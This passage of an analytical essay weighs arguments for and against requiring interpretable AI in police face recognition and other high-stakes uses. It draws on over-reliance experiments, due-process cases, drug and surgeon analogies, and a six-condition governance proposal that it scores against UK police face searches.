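Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and criminal records from reviewers and shuffling the candidates, or at least revealing the scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that deciding before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since Hua's participants still over-relied on the system after giving their own answers first. But those first answers were recorded, so a court could see which decisions changed after the participants saw the system's advice.

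Even reviewers who see no advice miss many false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial algorithms, without telling them what the algorithms had decided. The test was deliberately hard, because the team chose the highest-scoring false matches in each range. Reviewers caught some, but were less likely to catch those that had passed a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the number of false matches but makes each remaining one harder for a reviewer to spot. Results also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy.

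### Police, courts and armed forces

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of over-reliance was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Trained forensic examiners may therefore do better than these results suggest. But Jabbour's participants were clinicians working on realistic cases. And in an experiment described by Stewart and Kukucka, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a match with a print when researchers had randomly put it at the top of the list. Many police users aren't trained examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

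Most of the face experiments used single pairs, about half of which showed the same person. At a passport gate, nearly all pairs match. Kokje and colleagues found that reducing mismatches to 10 or 5 per cent of pairs did not significantly change overall accuracy, although people were worse at judging mismatches than matches throughout. On a police candidate list, by contrast, nearly everyone is the wrong person. Investigators can also look for an alibi or other evidence, which these participants couldn't do. None of the experiments tested jurors, who would hear an expert witness give the explanation and the other side's lawyer question it.

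None of these studies tested military operators either. Hua's participants changed their answers more often when they had two seconds to look at the faces than when they had ten, which may be relevant to operators who have to decide quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in aviation and monitoring tasks, where people acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. An explanation of each output can't help with the second kind of error, because when an object detector misses a truck, it draws no box on the image and there is no output to explain.

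### Deciding one case or auditing a model

An auditor can compare hundreds of heat maps, look for a pattern and test it by editing images, whereas an officer or a clinician has to decide one case at a time. The clinicians in Jabbour's study each saw three cases with a biased model. An auditor who sorted many cases by age would have a much better chance of noticing that the model responded to bone instead of lungs in patients over 80, and could then check whether its predictions jumped at that age. Researchers found the source tag on the horse photographs and the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays in roughly this way.

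The evidence therefore supports explanations more for auditing than for deciding single cases, but the audit evidence consists mostly of successes by specialists, with no comparison group and no count of the faults they missed. The case-level results come from controlled experiments with hundreds of people. Kim and colleagues left out methods that describe a whole network because they were studying help with individual decisions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which people using heat maps to debug models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead of the maps.

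A good experiment would give several teams of auditors the same models, some with planted shortcuts, and let only half the teams use explanations. Until someone does this for face recognition, a rule that requires a heat map with every match has little experimental support. Letting independent auditors inspect the model before deployment would probably work better, provided they also test whatever the maps suggest.

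## Why might accuracy not be enough?

Explanations from current methods seldom help people catch a model's mistakes. This weakens the case for requiring interpretability but doesn't settle it, because supporters have other reasons. The man whose photograph came up first in the search for the shop thief may have to fight the accusation. An officer must decide whether to believe the match, and the police force needs some idea of when its software will fail. The state may also owe the man its reasons, even if he is guilty.

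### Fighting the accusation

The argument from contestability starts from the premise, which few people dispute, that someone the state accuses of a crime must have a real chance to show that the accusation is wrong. A defendant identified by a face search can't show this from the system's average error rate, which is the same whether the match was right or wrong. To challenge the match, the defendant needs to know what the system relied on to produce it.

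Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* that a black box that works on average may still have failed in the case before the court. They want courts to presume against black box AI in criminal cases and to make the government show something like a compelling interest before using it. They argue that reliability matters even if police use a face match only as a lead. By analogy, if the FBI paid millions of dollars to secret informants, judges would want to know whether the informants were reliable, even if none of them ever testified.

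Rane (2025) argues in *Position* that due process requires notice of the reasons for a decision, so that people can dispute those reasons at the hearing. The makers of older scoring tools knew the reasons but hid them, whereas the makers of a deep network often don't know them, so ordering a vendor to publish everything still wouldn't produce proper notice. Rane concludes that governments should not use such models at all for decisions subject to due process.

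A low false match rate on similar photographs is a good reason to think that this match is right. But the man who was matched cannot use that rate to argue that he is an exception.

However, the examples in both papers mostly concern secrecy. Rane's main success story is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 case about a statistical tool that Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state built the tool from only 733 records and estimated that it gave 15 per cent of people too little. The court found the state's notices inadequate because people couldn't work out why their budgets had fallen, and it rejected the claim that the tool was a trade secret. Garrett and Rudin describe New York's software for analysing mixed DNA samples, which the city's laboratory abandoned after a judge ordered the release of the code and experts found serious flaws in it. In Broward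 County, Florida, courts apparently spent years using a COMPAS score designed for parole to make pretrial decisions. People could understand these faults once they could see them, so the cases support disclosure but give little evidence that disclosure isn't enough.

An innocent man often can't prove where he was on an ordinary afternoon months ago, and then his best defence may be to challenge the search. This limits the best objection to the contestability argument, which is that the man can defend himself without knowing anything about the network, because an alibi would show that he isn't the thief.

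A defendant's expert could test a match by rerunning the search with the unedited still, or with another frame from the same video. If the search then ranks somebody else first, a jury can see that the match is fragile without understanding how the network works. In *People v. Collins*, one of the DNA cases that Garrett and Rudin discuss, the judge objected that defence experts couldn't use the program to try out their own theories of the case.

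Defendants need to be able to contest the software's result, which is a reason for disclosure, including access to the version that the police ran. A faithful explanation of the result in the particular case would also help, but Garrett and Rudin warn that post hoc explanations tend to be wrong in borderline cases, which are the ones a defendant would most want explained. Contesting the result doesn't require anyone to have a mechanistic understanding of the network.

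### Deciding whether to believe the match

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that there is a case for explanations even if only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so better software leads to better decisions only if that person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An officer can't tell from a general accuracy figure which matches to overrule.

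Buijsman cites experiments in which people made poor use of accurate systems:

- Yin and colleagues told some people that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with it 81 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent, a small difference for such different claims.
- Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. They scored 53.9 per cent, slightly worse than the 55.5 per cent of people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed.
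- Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters software for judging job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, and put in less effort.

None of these tasks involved faces, but in the face-matching experiments, too, people who had a system's advice often did worse than the system alone.

The obvious objection is that heat maps and similar explanations have rarely improved people's decisions, a finding Buijsman accepts. The reply is that participants in these studies also got no better at predicting what the system would do, so the explanations never gave them any understanding, and the studies can't show what real understanding would achieve. That is fair, but the argument then depends on explanations that provide such understanding, which no face recognition vendor can yet supply.

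A little direct evidence supports Buijsman. Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that either only answered or also explained its answers. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. But Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

An officer judging a match needs grounds specific to that match, but they don't have to come from inside the network. A general accuracy figure isn't specific to the match. A likelihood ratio calibrated on stills as blurred as the probe image would be, and so would a warning that the probe image is too poor to search. The officer's need is therefore a reason to provide information about each case, but it is a reason to explain how the network reached each match only where such explanations have been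 shown to help officers reject wrong matches.

### When conditions change

Testers can't try every condition a model might be used in. But if engineers knew what the model depended on, they could work out which changes in conditions would matter, and so when its past accuracy would no longer predict how well it performs.

Buijsman mentions a Tesla that slowed down on the highway because its software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The mistake is easy to explain afterwards, since the moon can be round and orange. An engineer who had known beforehand that the network recognised an orange light by its shape and colour, and ignored the casing, might have asked what else could look like one. Similarly, knowing which features a face network uses would help a police force predict how new cameras with heavy noise reduction will affect its scores. The scores will probably change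 if the network relies on fine skin texture, but they may not if it relies on the broad shape of the face.

Critics can answer that nobody understands a face network well enough to make such predictions, and that retesting after every change of camera is a more dependable safeguard. The force should certainly retest. But retesting covers only the changes someone has noticed, and monitoring works only if someone discovers the errors. A driver notices when the car brakes for the moon, but a police force may never learn that a search missed the thief, because it sees only a list of other people.

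Of the arguments here, only this one requires mechanistic understanding, though partial understanding would be enough. Engineers would need to know enough about which features the model depends on to say which changes require a new test, but they wouldn't need to account for every weight.

Understanding a network might also help engineers repair a fault they have found, but Buijsman suspects this is partly wishful thinking. They have few ways to correct a network apart from retraining it, and changing one internal feature can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

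### Reasons owed to the person

One objection to relying on accuracy alone is that the state may use its power against people only for reasons it can give them, and "the computer gave you a high score" is not the right kind of reason. Buijsman gathers several versions of this idea. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, both to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to get its mistakes corrected. Lazar argues that power exercised through AI is democratically legitimate only if those who hold it can explain its use. These arguments concern how the state treats people, so they would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

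Explanations that show people how to get a different decision are of little use in face recognition. A person refused a loan because of debt can pay some of it off and apply again, but a man matched to a photo in a gallery can't change the distance between his eyes. An explanation helps him almost only if he can use it to dispute the match.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that a good record is not an explanation. If the world's best surgeon leaves a sponge in a patient, it's no use telling the nurse that the decision must have been good because of who made it. But Robbins objects that the demand for reasons applies to decisions, not to whatever produces them. Parents ask a child to explain why she hit her brother, not why she suddenly started dancing. In the shop case, the arrest needs explaining, and an officer who found the stolen goods in the man's flat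 can explain it regardless of how the face search worked.

That answer works only if the decision was actually based on the other evidence. Rane makes a related criticism of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a secret COMPAS score at sentencing because the score had not determined the outcome. Rane asks why a court would use a score that makes no difference, and argues that it should examine one that does. A face search can partly avoid this problem, because it can help police decide where to look without being any part of the grounds for an arrest. The problem remains if an officer arrests the man based on the match and a glance at two photographs.

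Respect for the man therefore requires explaining his particular arrest in terms of evidence he can dispute. It also requires telling him that a face search led the police to him, since he would otherwise misunderstand why they came. It doesn't require explaining how the network works.

### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins also argues that requiring explanations for AI outputs defeats the purpose of using AI. A person can use an explanation to accept or reject an output only if they can tell whether the model relied on acceptable considerations. But if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we can write them into ordinary software whose steps anyone can follow, and the opaque model is unnecessary.

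The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people who can judge considerations can also program them. It is often much easier to check a reason than to produce one. Anyone can see that a letter printed on an X-ray is a bad reason to diagnose COVID-19, but nobody can write down rules for finding the disease in the pixels. Similarly, a forensic examiner can see that two faces share an unusual scar without being able to program a computer to find scars in any light.

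In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) in effect replies that networks are valuable because they find patterns people can't put into words, so an explanation in words is like a translation from a language nobody can read. A reviewer who looks for race among the features might miss a combination of harmless-looking ones that stands in for it. The claim is too general, because testers can check some explanations by editing the image and watching the output, as DeGrave's team did with the letters. The objection is more troubling for face recognition, where researchers can't name most of the features they find.

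For sentencing and bail, a useful response to the catch-22 is to write the considerations down. Garrett and Rudin reproduce a formula from New Mexico that predicts whether a defendant will be accused of a new crime before trial. It assigns up to 13 points, including two for being 22 or younger and three for having had another charge pending. A defendant can point out that the court has counted a conviction that wasn't his, or argue that youth shouldn't count against anyone. Garrett and Rudin would call this formula a glass box. Robbins recommends much the same thing, but would call it old-fashioned automation.

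Garrett and Rudin claim that the government loses nothing by using an interpretable model. This claim is much stronger for risk scores than for face searches, because nobody can write a score sheet that tells millions of faces apart, and their evidence about vision models comes from classifying objects such as birds. They would also allow a black box with post hoc explanations if the government met a high burden of showing why an interpretable model couldn't do the job. Face search looks like a natural candidate for that exception.

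### Is identity different?

Unlike a risk score, a face search can also be checked against other evidence, which can show whether the man is the person in the still. In the 2025 paper, Robbins argues that explanations add nothing of ethical value when someone can check the output independently. A doctor whose software flags a mole as cancerous can order a biopsy, and doesn't need to know what the software saw. Robbins applies this to face recognition, arguing that it needs no explanation if someone can look at the person's face or check an identity document.

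Nobody can check a risk score in this way. If the judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. If the judge releases him, one outcome can't show whether his risk was 30 per cent. At the hearing, the defendant can contest only the data and the reasoning, so he has a much stronger claim to a model he can read. People can also object that a sentence is unfair because it depends on age, even if age predicts crime. It would be odd to call a face search unfair for relying on eyebrows unless this made it less accurate for some people than for others.

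Robbins's argument works well at a passport gate, where the traveller is present with the document. The gate also leaves refusals to an officer, which resembles a health insurer's arrangement that Buijsman recommends. The insurer's software approves straightforward claims and a person examines the rest without AI help, so every refusal comes from somebody who can explain it.

The argument is weaker for a police search, because looking at the faces again is hardly an independent check. The software chose the man because he resembles the person in the still, and an innocent man whom it chose will often look similar to a human reviewer as well. Take the earlier example of a search of a million faces, in which about 32 per cent of reported matches were right, or odds of 0.475 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of right matches and 60 per cent of wrong ones.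 Suppose also that phone records would place 90 per cent of guilty candidates near the shop at the time, but only 1 per cent of innocent ones. The odds after each check, if it counts against the man, are

$$0.475\times\frac{0.90}{0.60}\approx 0.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.475\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}\approx 43$$

The reviewer's agreement raises the chance that he is the thief from 32 to only 42 per cent, while the phone records raise it to 98 per cent. If the records instead show his phone was elsewhere, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

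An eyewitness may not be an independent check either. In *State v. Arteaga*, which Garrett and Rudin discuss, a New Jersey appeals court noted that if police build a set of photographs around a mistaken match, the witness has "no actual perpetrator to choose". The witness may then pick the wrongly matched man because he looks like the perpetrator, which is also why the software picked him.

Requiring police to find evidence that doesn't depend on the man's appearance before they arrest him would therefore probably protect him better than requiring the network to be interpretable. The check also has to happen before the harm does. Phone records that clear him after a week in a cell come too late, and nobody can undo an attack on a misidentified vehicle.

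Sometimes the only evidence the thief left is a blurred face on a recording. The accused man then can't point to fingerprints or phone records, so the dispute is about the comparison itself. This is when he has the strongest claim to see how the system performs on such images and to have his own expert rerun the search.

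## Why do many practitioners reject an interpretability requirement?

Many researchers and forensic scientists think that proper testing is enough to justify using a vision model. For example, an expert can rerun a face search, or measure how well the software performs on blurred stills, without understanding the network. Much of their argument comes from medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work.

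Practitioners disagree about whether interpretability is necessary. For *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked a small group of machine learning researchers about interpretability and other issues. Kyunghyun Cho thought interpretability extremely useful but perhaps not necessary for deploying a system. Melanie Mitchell thought it essential for assessing whether a system is robust and trustworthy. Max Welling, who boards aeroplanes without knowing how their software works, was fairly content with certification for a particular use. But he thought opaque reasoning would be unacceptable in some applications, such as decisions that affect people's lives. Those decisions presumably include face searches that lead to arrests.

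### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models with drugs. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) recounts his examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. If good results can justify prescribing these drugs, it seems that good results could also justify relying on an accurate but opaque model. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London's warning that when people put explanations above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted".

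Believing an explanation can do harm, too. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

Cho, then working on antibody design at the drug company Genentech, made the same comparison in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues. A randomised trial can show that a drug works for a carefully defined condition and population, even if nobody knows the mechanism. Cho added that knowing the mechanism helps researchers guess who else the drug will work for, which makes trials easier and unpleasant surprises rarer. This is close to the earlier argument about changing conditions, and it gives even people who rely on trials a reason to want some understanding.

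The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than face recognition software has met. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to the kind of patients it is meant for and compare their health with that of similar patients who don't receive it. Doctors and regulators then watch for side effects. A benchmark is more like a laboratory experiment that comes before the trial. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police software, for example, used posed photographs and ended once the software had produced its list of candidates.

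A police force could run a randomised trial of face search by taking all the cases with a usable image, randomly choosing half for a search, and comparing how many crimes investigators solved and how many innocent people they arrested in each half. The trial would need many cases, because even if 3,000 searches led to no wrongful arrests, the force could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the 291,341 searches that UK forces ran in the year to March 2026 could have led to about 290 wrongful arrests.

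Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out two other differences. Aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. And how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. The first difference matters less for police software, which usually stays the same until the vendor releases a new version, though the cameras and the gallery still change. The second matters more because nobody could have asked for a version of aspirin with a simpler mechanism, but a police force can ask vendors for a network that compares faces patch by patch.

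They also describe how a model's errors can go unnoticed. Suppose a model learns that patients from one postcode tend to have more severe cancer because of a toxic factory there. If the factory later closes, the model may keep overestimating the danger, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. These patients appear to have been treated successfully, so only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake. Wrongful convictions are similarly hard to spot because they are recorded as solved crimes.

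The drug comparison is therefore a good argument for allowing an opaque model that has been through something like a clinical trial, but a poor one for allowing a model based only on its benchmark results.

### The surgeon with the better record

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an opaque machine surgeon and a human surgeon with a lower cure rate. He asked whether they would want the machine to be illegal. Most patients would probably want at least to have the choice.

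Critics of interpretability requirements have called a preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to consider this. Greater accuracy doesn't help patients if doctors won't use the system. This reply doesn't apply to the police, who already use opaque software on a large scale.

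A better reply for the shop thief case is that Hinton's patient chooses the surgeon and stands to benefit, while the man whose photograph came up first didn't agree to the search. The shopkeeper and the public benefit if the search works, but he is arrested if it fails.

Some medical decisions resemble his situation more closely. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions to stop treatment that doctors think can no longer help. Families often dispute these decisions, partly because of a lack of openness about the reasons, so a black box may be poorly suited to such decisions. But the paper also considers whether better accuracy could make up for the loss of transparency.

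However, consent alone can't settle the matter, because suspects don't consent to eyewitnesses or detectives either, and the police use both. If someone has to bear a risk he didn't choose, the police should keep it small and give him a way to challenge the result, but they can do both without anyone understanding the network.

Hinton's comparison also assumes that we know both cure rates. The equivalent figures for policing would be how often investigators arrest the right person with and without a face search. Neither NIST nor the National Physical Laboratory measures this. They measure how often the software finds the right face, which is only one step towards arresting the right person.

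The comparison does count against banning the software and leaving the job to ordinary officers. In the experiments described earlier, most people matched faces less accurately than the software did, so a ban might replace one opaque method with another that is less accurate.

### Can people explain themselves any better?

In University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton makes that last point with the example of a handwritten number, which both people and neural networks can read without being able to explain how. The same is true of faces. A witness who recognises a neighbour on a recording usually can't say how they recognised him.

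In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues used this observation to argue that AI is held to a double standard. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) summarise the argument as a claim that people wrongly assume both that AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that human decisions can be effectively inspected. Courts do not require forensic examiners to explain how their visual cortex works.

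One answer is that we can question an examiner, and she can lose her job if she misleads a court. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the human brain is a black box and that people make up explanations for their decisions afterwards, but notes that a patient can talk to a doctor and probe the decision. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* adds that people can be answerable for breaking a commitment, whereas an algorithm "answers for nothing". It distinguishes trusting a colleague, who can betray us, from relying on a bridge, which can only fail.

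Cross-examination probably reveals less about how the examiner recognised the face than this answer suggests. If she points to the shape of the ear, she may be giving a reason she thought of afterwards. A lawyer can more usefully ask how she scored in proficiency tests, how good the images were, and whether she knew the software's result before she looked. The lawyer can check her answers against records, and could put almost the same questions to whoever ran the software.

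Face-comparison software is in one respect easier to test than a human examiner. A laboratory can run it on thousands of pairs of photographs in an afternoon, then change one detail and run them again. Nobody can test a human examiner this way, because examiners get tired and remember the faces.

There is a decent reason to test the software more strictly than human examiners, though. An examiner's blind spot affects only her own cases, but a network's blind spot causes the same mistakes in every police force that uses it, and a second force using the same network won't catch them. That justifies a double standard for testing, but a double standard for mechanistic understanding is much harder to defend. A person also has to be accountable for the software's mistakes, because the software can't be.

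### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma try to explain why someone can be justified in believing a black box, using a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, from checks that the results hold under different assumptions, from the record of similar systems, and from expert judgement. If a hospital has such evidence for a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, its staff are justified in believing that a particular dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

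Durán and Jongsma add that being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Similarly, an officer might reasonably believe that a match is probably right without yet being justified in arresting anyone.

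Véliz and colleagues noticed an inconsistency in the theory. Durán and Jongsma say reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere in the same article they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If transparency were necessary for this, the theory would support an interpretability requirement.

Durán's later work settles this in favour of the weaker view. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to forensic comparisons of faces and voices, and treats a full explanation of the algorithm as one more piece of evidence. Such an explanation would strengthen the case for believing the output, but other evidence can be enough without it. Three of the paper's four authors work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, in the division that deals with biometric traces, so they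 have a professional interest in courts accepting such methods.

They sort the evidence into technical, scientific and social kinds, and use a notorious 2016 study to show why accuracy alone is not enough. Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported about 90 per cent accuracy. The police had supplied the photographs of criminals, while the others came from the web, so the network could have learned to recognise the source of a photograph.

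Durán and colleagues point out that Wu and Zhang could have explained a classification by listing facial traits such as the distance between the eyes. But we would still have no reason to believe the classification, because no sound theory connects faces to criminality. By contrast, we know that faces can identify people, so face matching is at least possible.

This is a strong argument against treating interpretability as sufficient. It's a weaker defence of any particular face matcher, since a task can be possible even though the network does it badly or relies partly on the camera. The technical evidence therefore has to come from images like those in the case. Durán and colleagues accept this. They defend a likelihood ratio calibrated on images with similar lighting, pose and resolution and interpreted by a trained expert. The top name on a police candidate list comes without that calibration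 or expert interpretation.

The theory has another weakness, which Durán and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the software is proprietary, experts may not know how the vendor trained it. In such cases, they suggest giving more weight to social evidence, such as certification, published standards and acceptance by other scientists, and giving experts a say in the final decision. They also expect judges and juries to rely mostly on social evidence because it is easier to follow. But then the less a vendor discloses, the more a court must depend on agreement among experts who have not been able to examine the product properly.

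There is no agreed way to combine the evidence, so one expert may prefer the most accurate system and another the one that other scientists have examined most closely. Durán and colleagues also concede that their argument fails if the right to a fair trial requires explainable methods.

Other supporters of a performance standard have more obvious interests. Idemia's August 2026 press release promotes its software with rankings and error rates, and a rule based on such figures would suit a company that already does well on them. The police want investigative leads. These interests are a reason to get the evidence from an independent laboratory rather than from vendors or the police, but they don't show that the reliability argument is wrong.

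### Explanations that reassure

Some critics go further and argue that explanations can do harm by giving people false assurance, as Ghassemi and colleagues did about healthcare in 2021. In the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, Lipton said that when people feel uneasy about trusting a model, usually for a good reason, the vendor advertises a well-known explanation method, whose economic role is "often to placate a consumer". Lipton called the results of testing these methods with real users "overwhelmingly negative" and observed that companies marketed them anyway.

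Durán and Jongsma make a more philosophical argument. To explain an opaque algorithm, developers often use a second program, which draws a heat map or a decision tree. But the user has no better grounds for trusting the second program than the first, so this only moves the problem of trust. The second program may leave out important variables or make the algorithm look simpler than it is.

This objection is weaker than it seems. By Durán and Jongsma's own theory, people are justified in trusting an opaque process that has proved reliable, and the same applies to a heat map method. DeGrave's team checked their heat maps by editing the X-rays. Some methods also aren't very opaque. A plain gradient is a short formula, although people can easily misread it.

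Having no explanation also causes problems. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes two for clinicians who can't follow a system's reasoning: they can't tell whether bias or a spurious cue has affected its output, and they can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. An officer who thinks the top candidate looks wrong faces the second problem, because without an explanation he can only accept the output or ignore it.

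A heat map may mislead the person checking a match, and in experiments so far heat maps have seldom helped people reject wrong answers. The risk of false assurance is therefore a sound objection to a law that requires an explanation with every match. Under such a law, vendors would have an incentive to supply whatever explanation was cheapest to produce and looked most convincing. The objection doesn't apply to auditors who use explanations to find things to test.

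### Has interpretability research delivered?

If post hoc explanations are unreliable, a legislature might ask for mechanistic understanding instead. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that research into mechanistic understanding has not produced it. Preetum Nakkiran had already expressed doubts in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues. In Nakkiran's strong sense, we would understand a vision model if a person could write, without using any data, a program that performed nearly as well. Nakkiran expected this would never happen, but still valued the research as a first step towards a theory.

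Engineers could know roughly which features a face matcher depends on without being able to rebuild it by hand, so a sensible interpretability requirement need not demand that ability.

Newer evidence concerns whether interpretability methods are useful. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites two results, both from language models. In a clinical setting, Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect signs of a hazard inside the model and how the model behaved in its output. Mechanistic methods couldn't make the model act on the information it held. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also used to split face templates into features, were worse at steering a model than prompting or further training.

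Konrad and colleagues reasonably conclude that understanding doesn't imply control, but inspectors don't usually need control. An auditor who discovers that a face matcher relies on the camera can refuse to approve the matcher and leave the vendor to fix it. The 53-point gap can even be read as support for looking inside, because if the internal signals revealed hazards that the answers didn't, a monitor that read those signals could have raised an alarm.

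A law that required mechanistic understanding now would in practice ban deep vision models from these uses. Interpretability researchers acknowledge that their work is unfinished, and Sharkey and colleagues published a long list of open problems in 2025. Researchers have since made progress by naming a few of the features in face networks, but nobody has used those features to predict when a face search will fail.

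### *The Open-Box Fallacy* and its six conditions

Many critics of interpretability requirements say only that testing is better. Konrad and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern Denmark, also propose what should replace these requirements. They accept that evidence about how a model works is relevant to whether people should use it, but they consider it a fallacy to treat that evidence as decisive.

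They also use the example of the surgeon, but with a different emphasis from Hinton's. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how she thinks, but it requires her to have passed examinations and worked under supervision. Afterwards, somebody tracks her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can stop her from practising. We therefore accept opaque surgeons because of these safeguards as well as their cure rates, and most AI systems have only some of the safeguards.

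Konrad and colleagues also argue that permission should cover a specific use of a model, not the model in general, because ability varies unpredictably between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but those who used it on one complex managerial task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. For face recognition, this means that a model's good record at passport gates doesn't justify using it to search with stills from shop cameras.

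They propose six conditions for any high-stakes use:

- The use stays within the area for which someone has authorised it.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Monitoring detects failures after release.
- A named person or body is responsible.
- Affected people can obtain reasons and appeal.
- Rules set in advance say what would cause the system to be restricted or withdrawn, and who decides.

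Each condition *v<sub>i</sub>* scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented for a particular use *d*, and 0 if it isn't. The lowest score decides:

$$VC_{\min}(d)=\min_i v_i(d)$$

A system that meets five of the six conditions would average 0.83, but its minimum is 0, so nobody may use it until it meets the sixth, however well it does on the others. Even a score of 1 only allows an institution to consider the system, and the institution may still reject it.

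The proposal is more developed than the evidence for it. Konrad and colleagues argue mainly from analogy with existing institutions, and don't show that systems which meet all six conditions cause less harm than others. They acknowledge that the measure isn't validated. The phrase "well enough documented" also leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

The rule proposed by Konrad and colleagues may also be stricter than it sounds. They rate the existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each condition, and all five areas have at least one low rating. Medicine's low rating is for monitoring. A 2024 review found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (9 per cent) included a prospective study of performance after release. Konrad and colleagues accept that this failure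 in monitoring would block authorisation under their rule.

Some of the other 630 devices presumably help patients. London's warning about what patients lose when we demand explanations applies here too, since a patient who goes without a useful device is no better off if it lacked a monitoring plan rather than an explanation. A regulator would probably have to give existing systems time to comply.

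### Scoring a police face search

Konrad and colleagues give criminal justice the lowest ratings of the five areas, but they base those ratings on risk scores such as COMPAS, not face searches. The facts already given about searches of the UK's Police National Database are enough to rate face searches roughly.

| Condition | What happens now | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | The laboratory tested sharp, posed photographs, but officers have also searched with blurred ones and with pictures of several people | Partly |
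| Independent checks | A national laboratory tested the software, but not with real stills and not together with the human review | Partly |
| Monitoring | Inspectors counted searches and criticised practice, but forces' reports of wrongful arrests can't reveal errors that nobody noticed | No |
| Responsibility | The police force that runs the search and makes the arrest is identifiable | Yes |
| Reasons and appeal | A defendant can dispute a match in court, but innocent people on a candidate list may never learn of it | Partly |
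| Withdrawal rules | Police chiefs raised the threshold because of bias, then lowered it again a month later when forces complained about losing leads | No |

Someone else might mark a few of these differently. The "yes" for responsibility is a little generous, because the Home Office chose the software and the National Police Chiefs' Council set the threshold. But the close calls don't change the result. If every "partly" counts as a pass, the search meets four of the six conditions and its average of 0.67 sounds tolerable, but its minimum is still 0.

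The last row is the most damaging. Nobody had agreed beforehand how much bias was too much, so complaints about lost leads prevailed. A rule could have required a higher threshold if searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a candidate more than a stated share of the time. The police could still have decided that the higher threshold lost too many leads, but they would have had to change a published rule to lower it.

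So *The Open-Box Fallacy*, which argues against making interpretability the test, would not allow this search either. Unlike an interpretability requirement, though, it sets conditions that the police know how to meet. They could limit searches to images of a tested quality. They could monitor errors by slipping searches with known answers into officers' ordinary work, including some for people who aren't in the gallery, and counting how often reviewers wrongly accept an innocent person as a match. They could also tell suspects that a face search had led to them. These measures would cost money and lose the police some leads, but none requires a breakthrough in interpretability.

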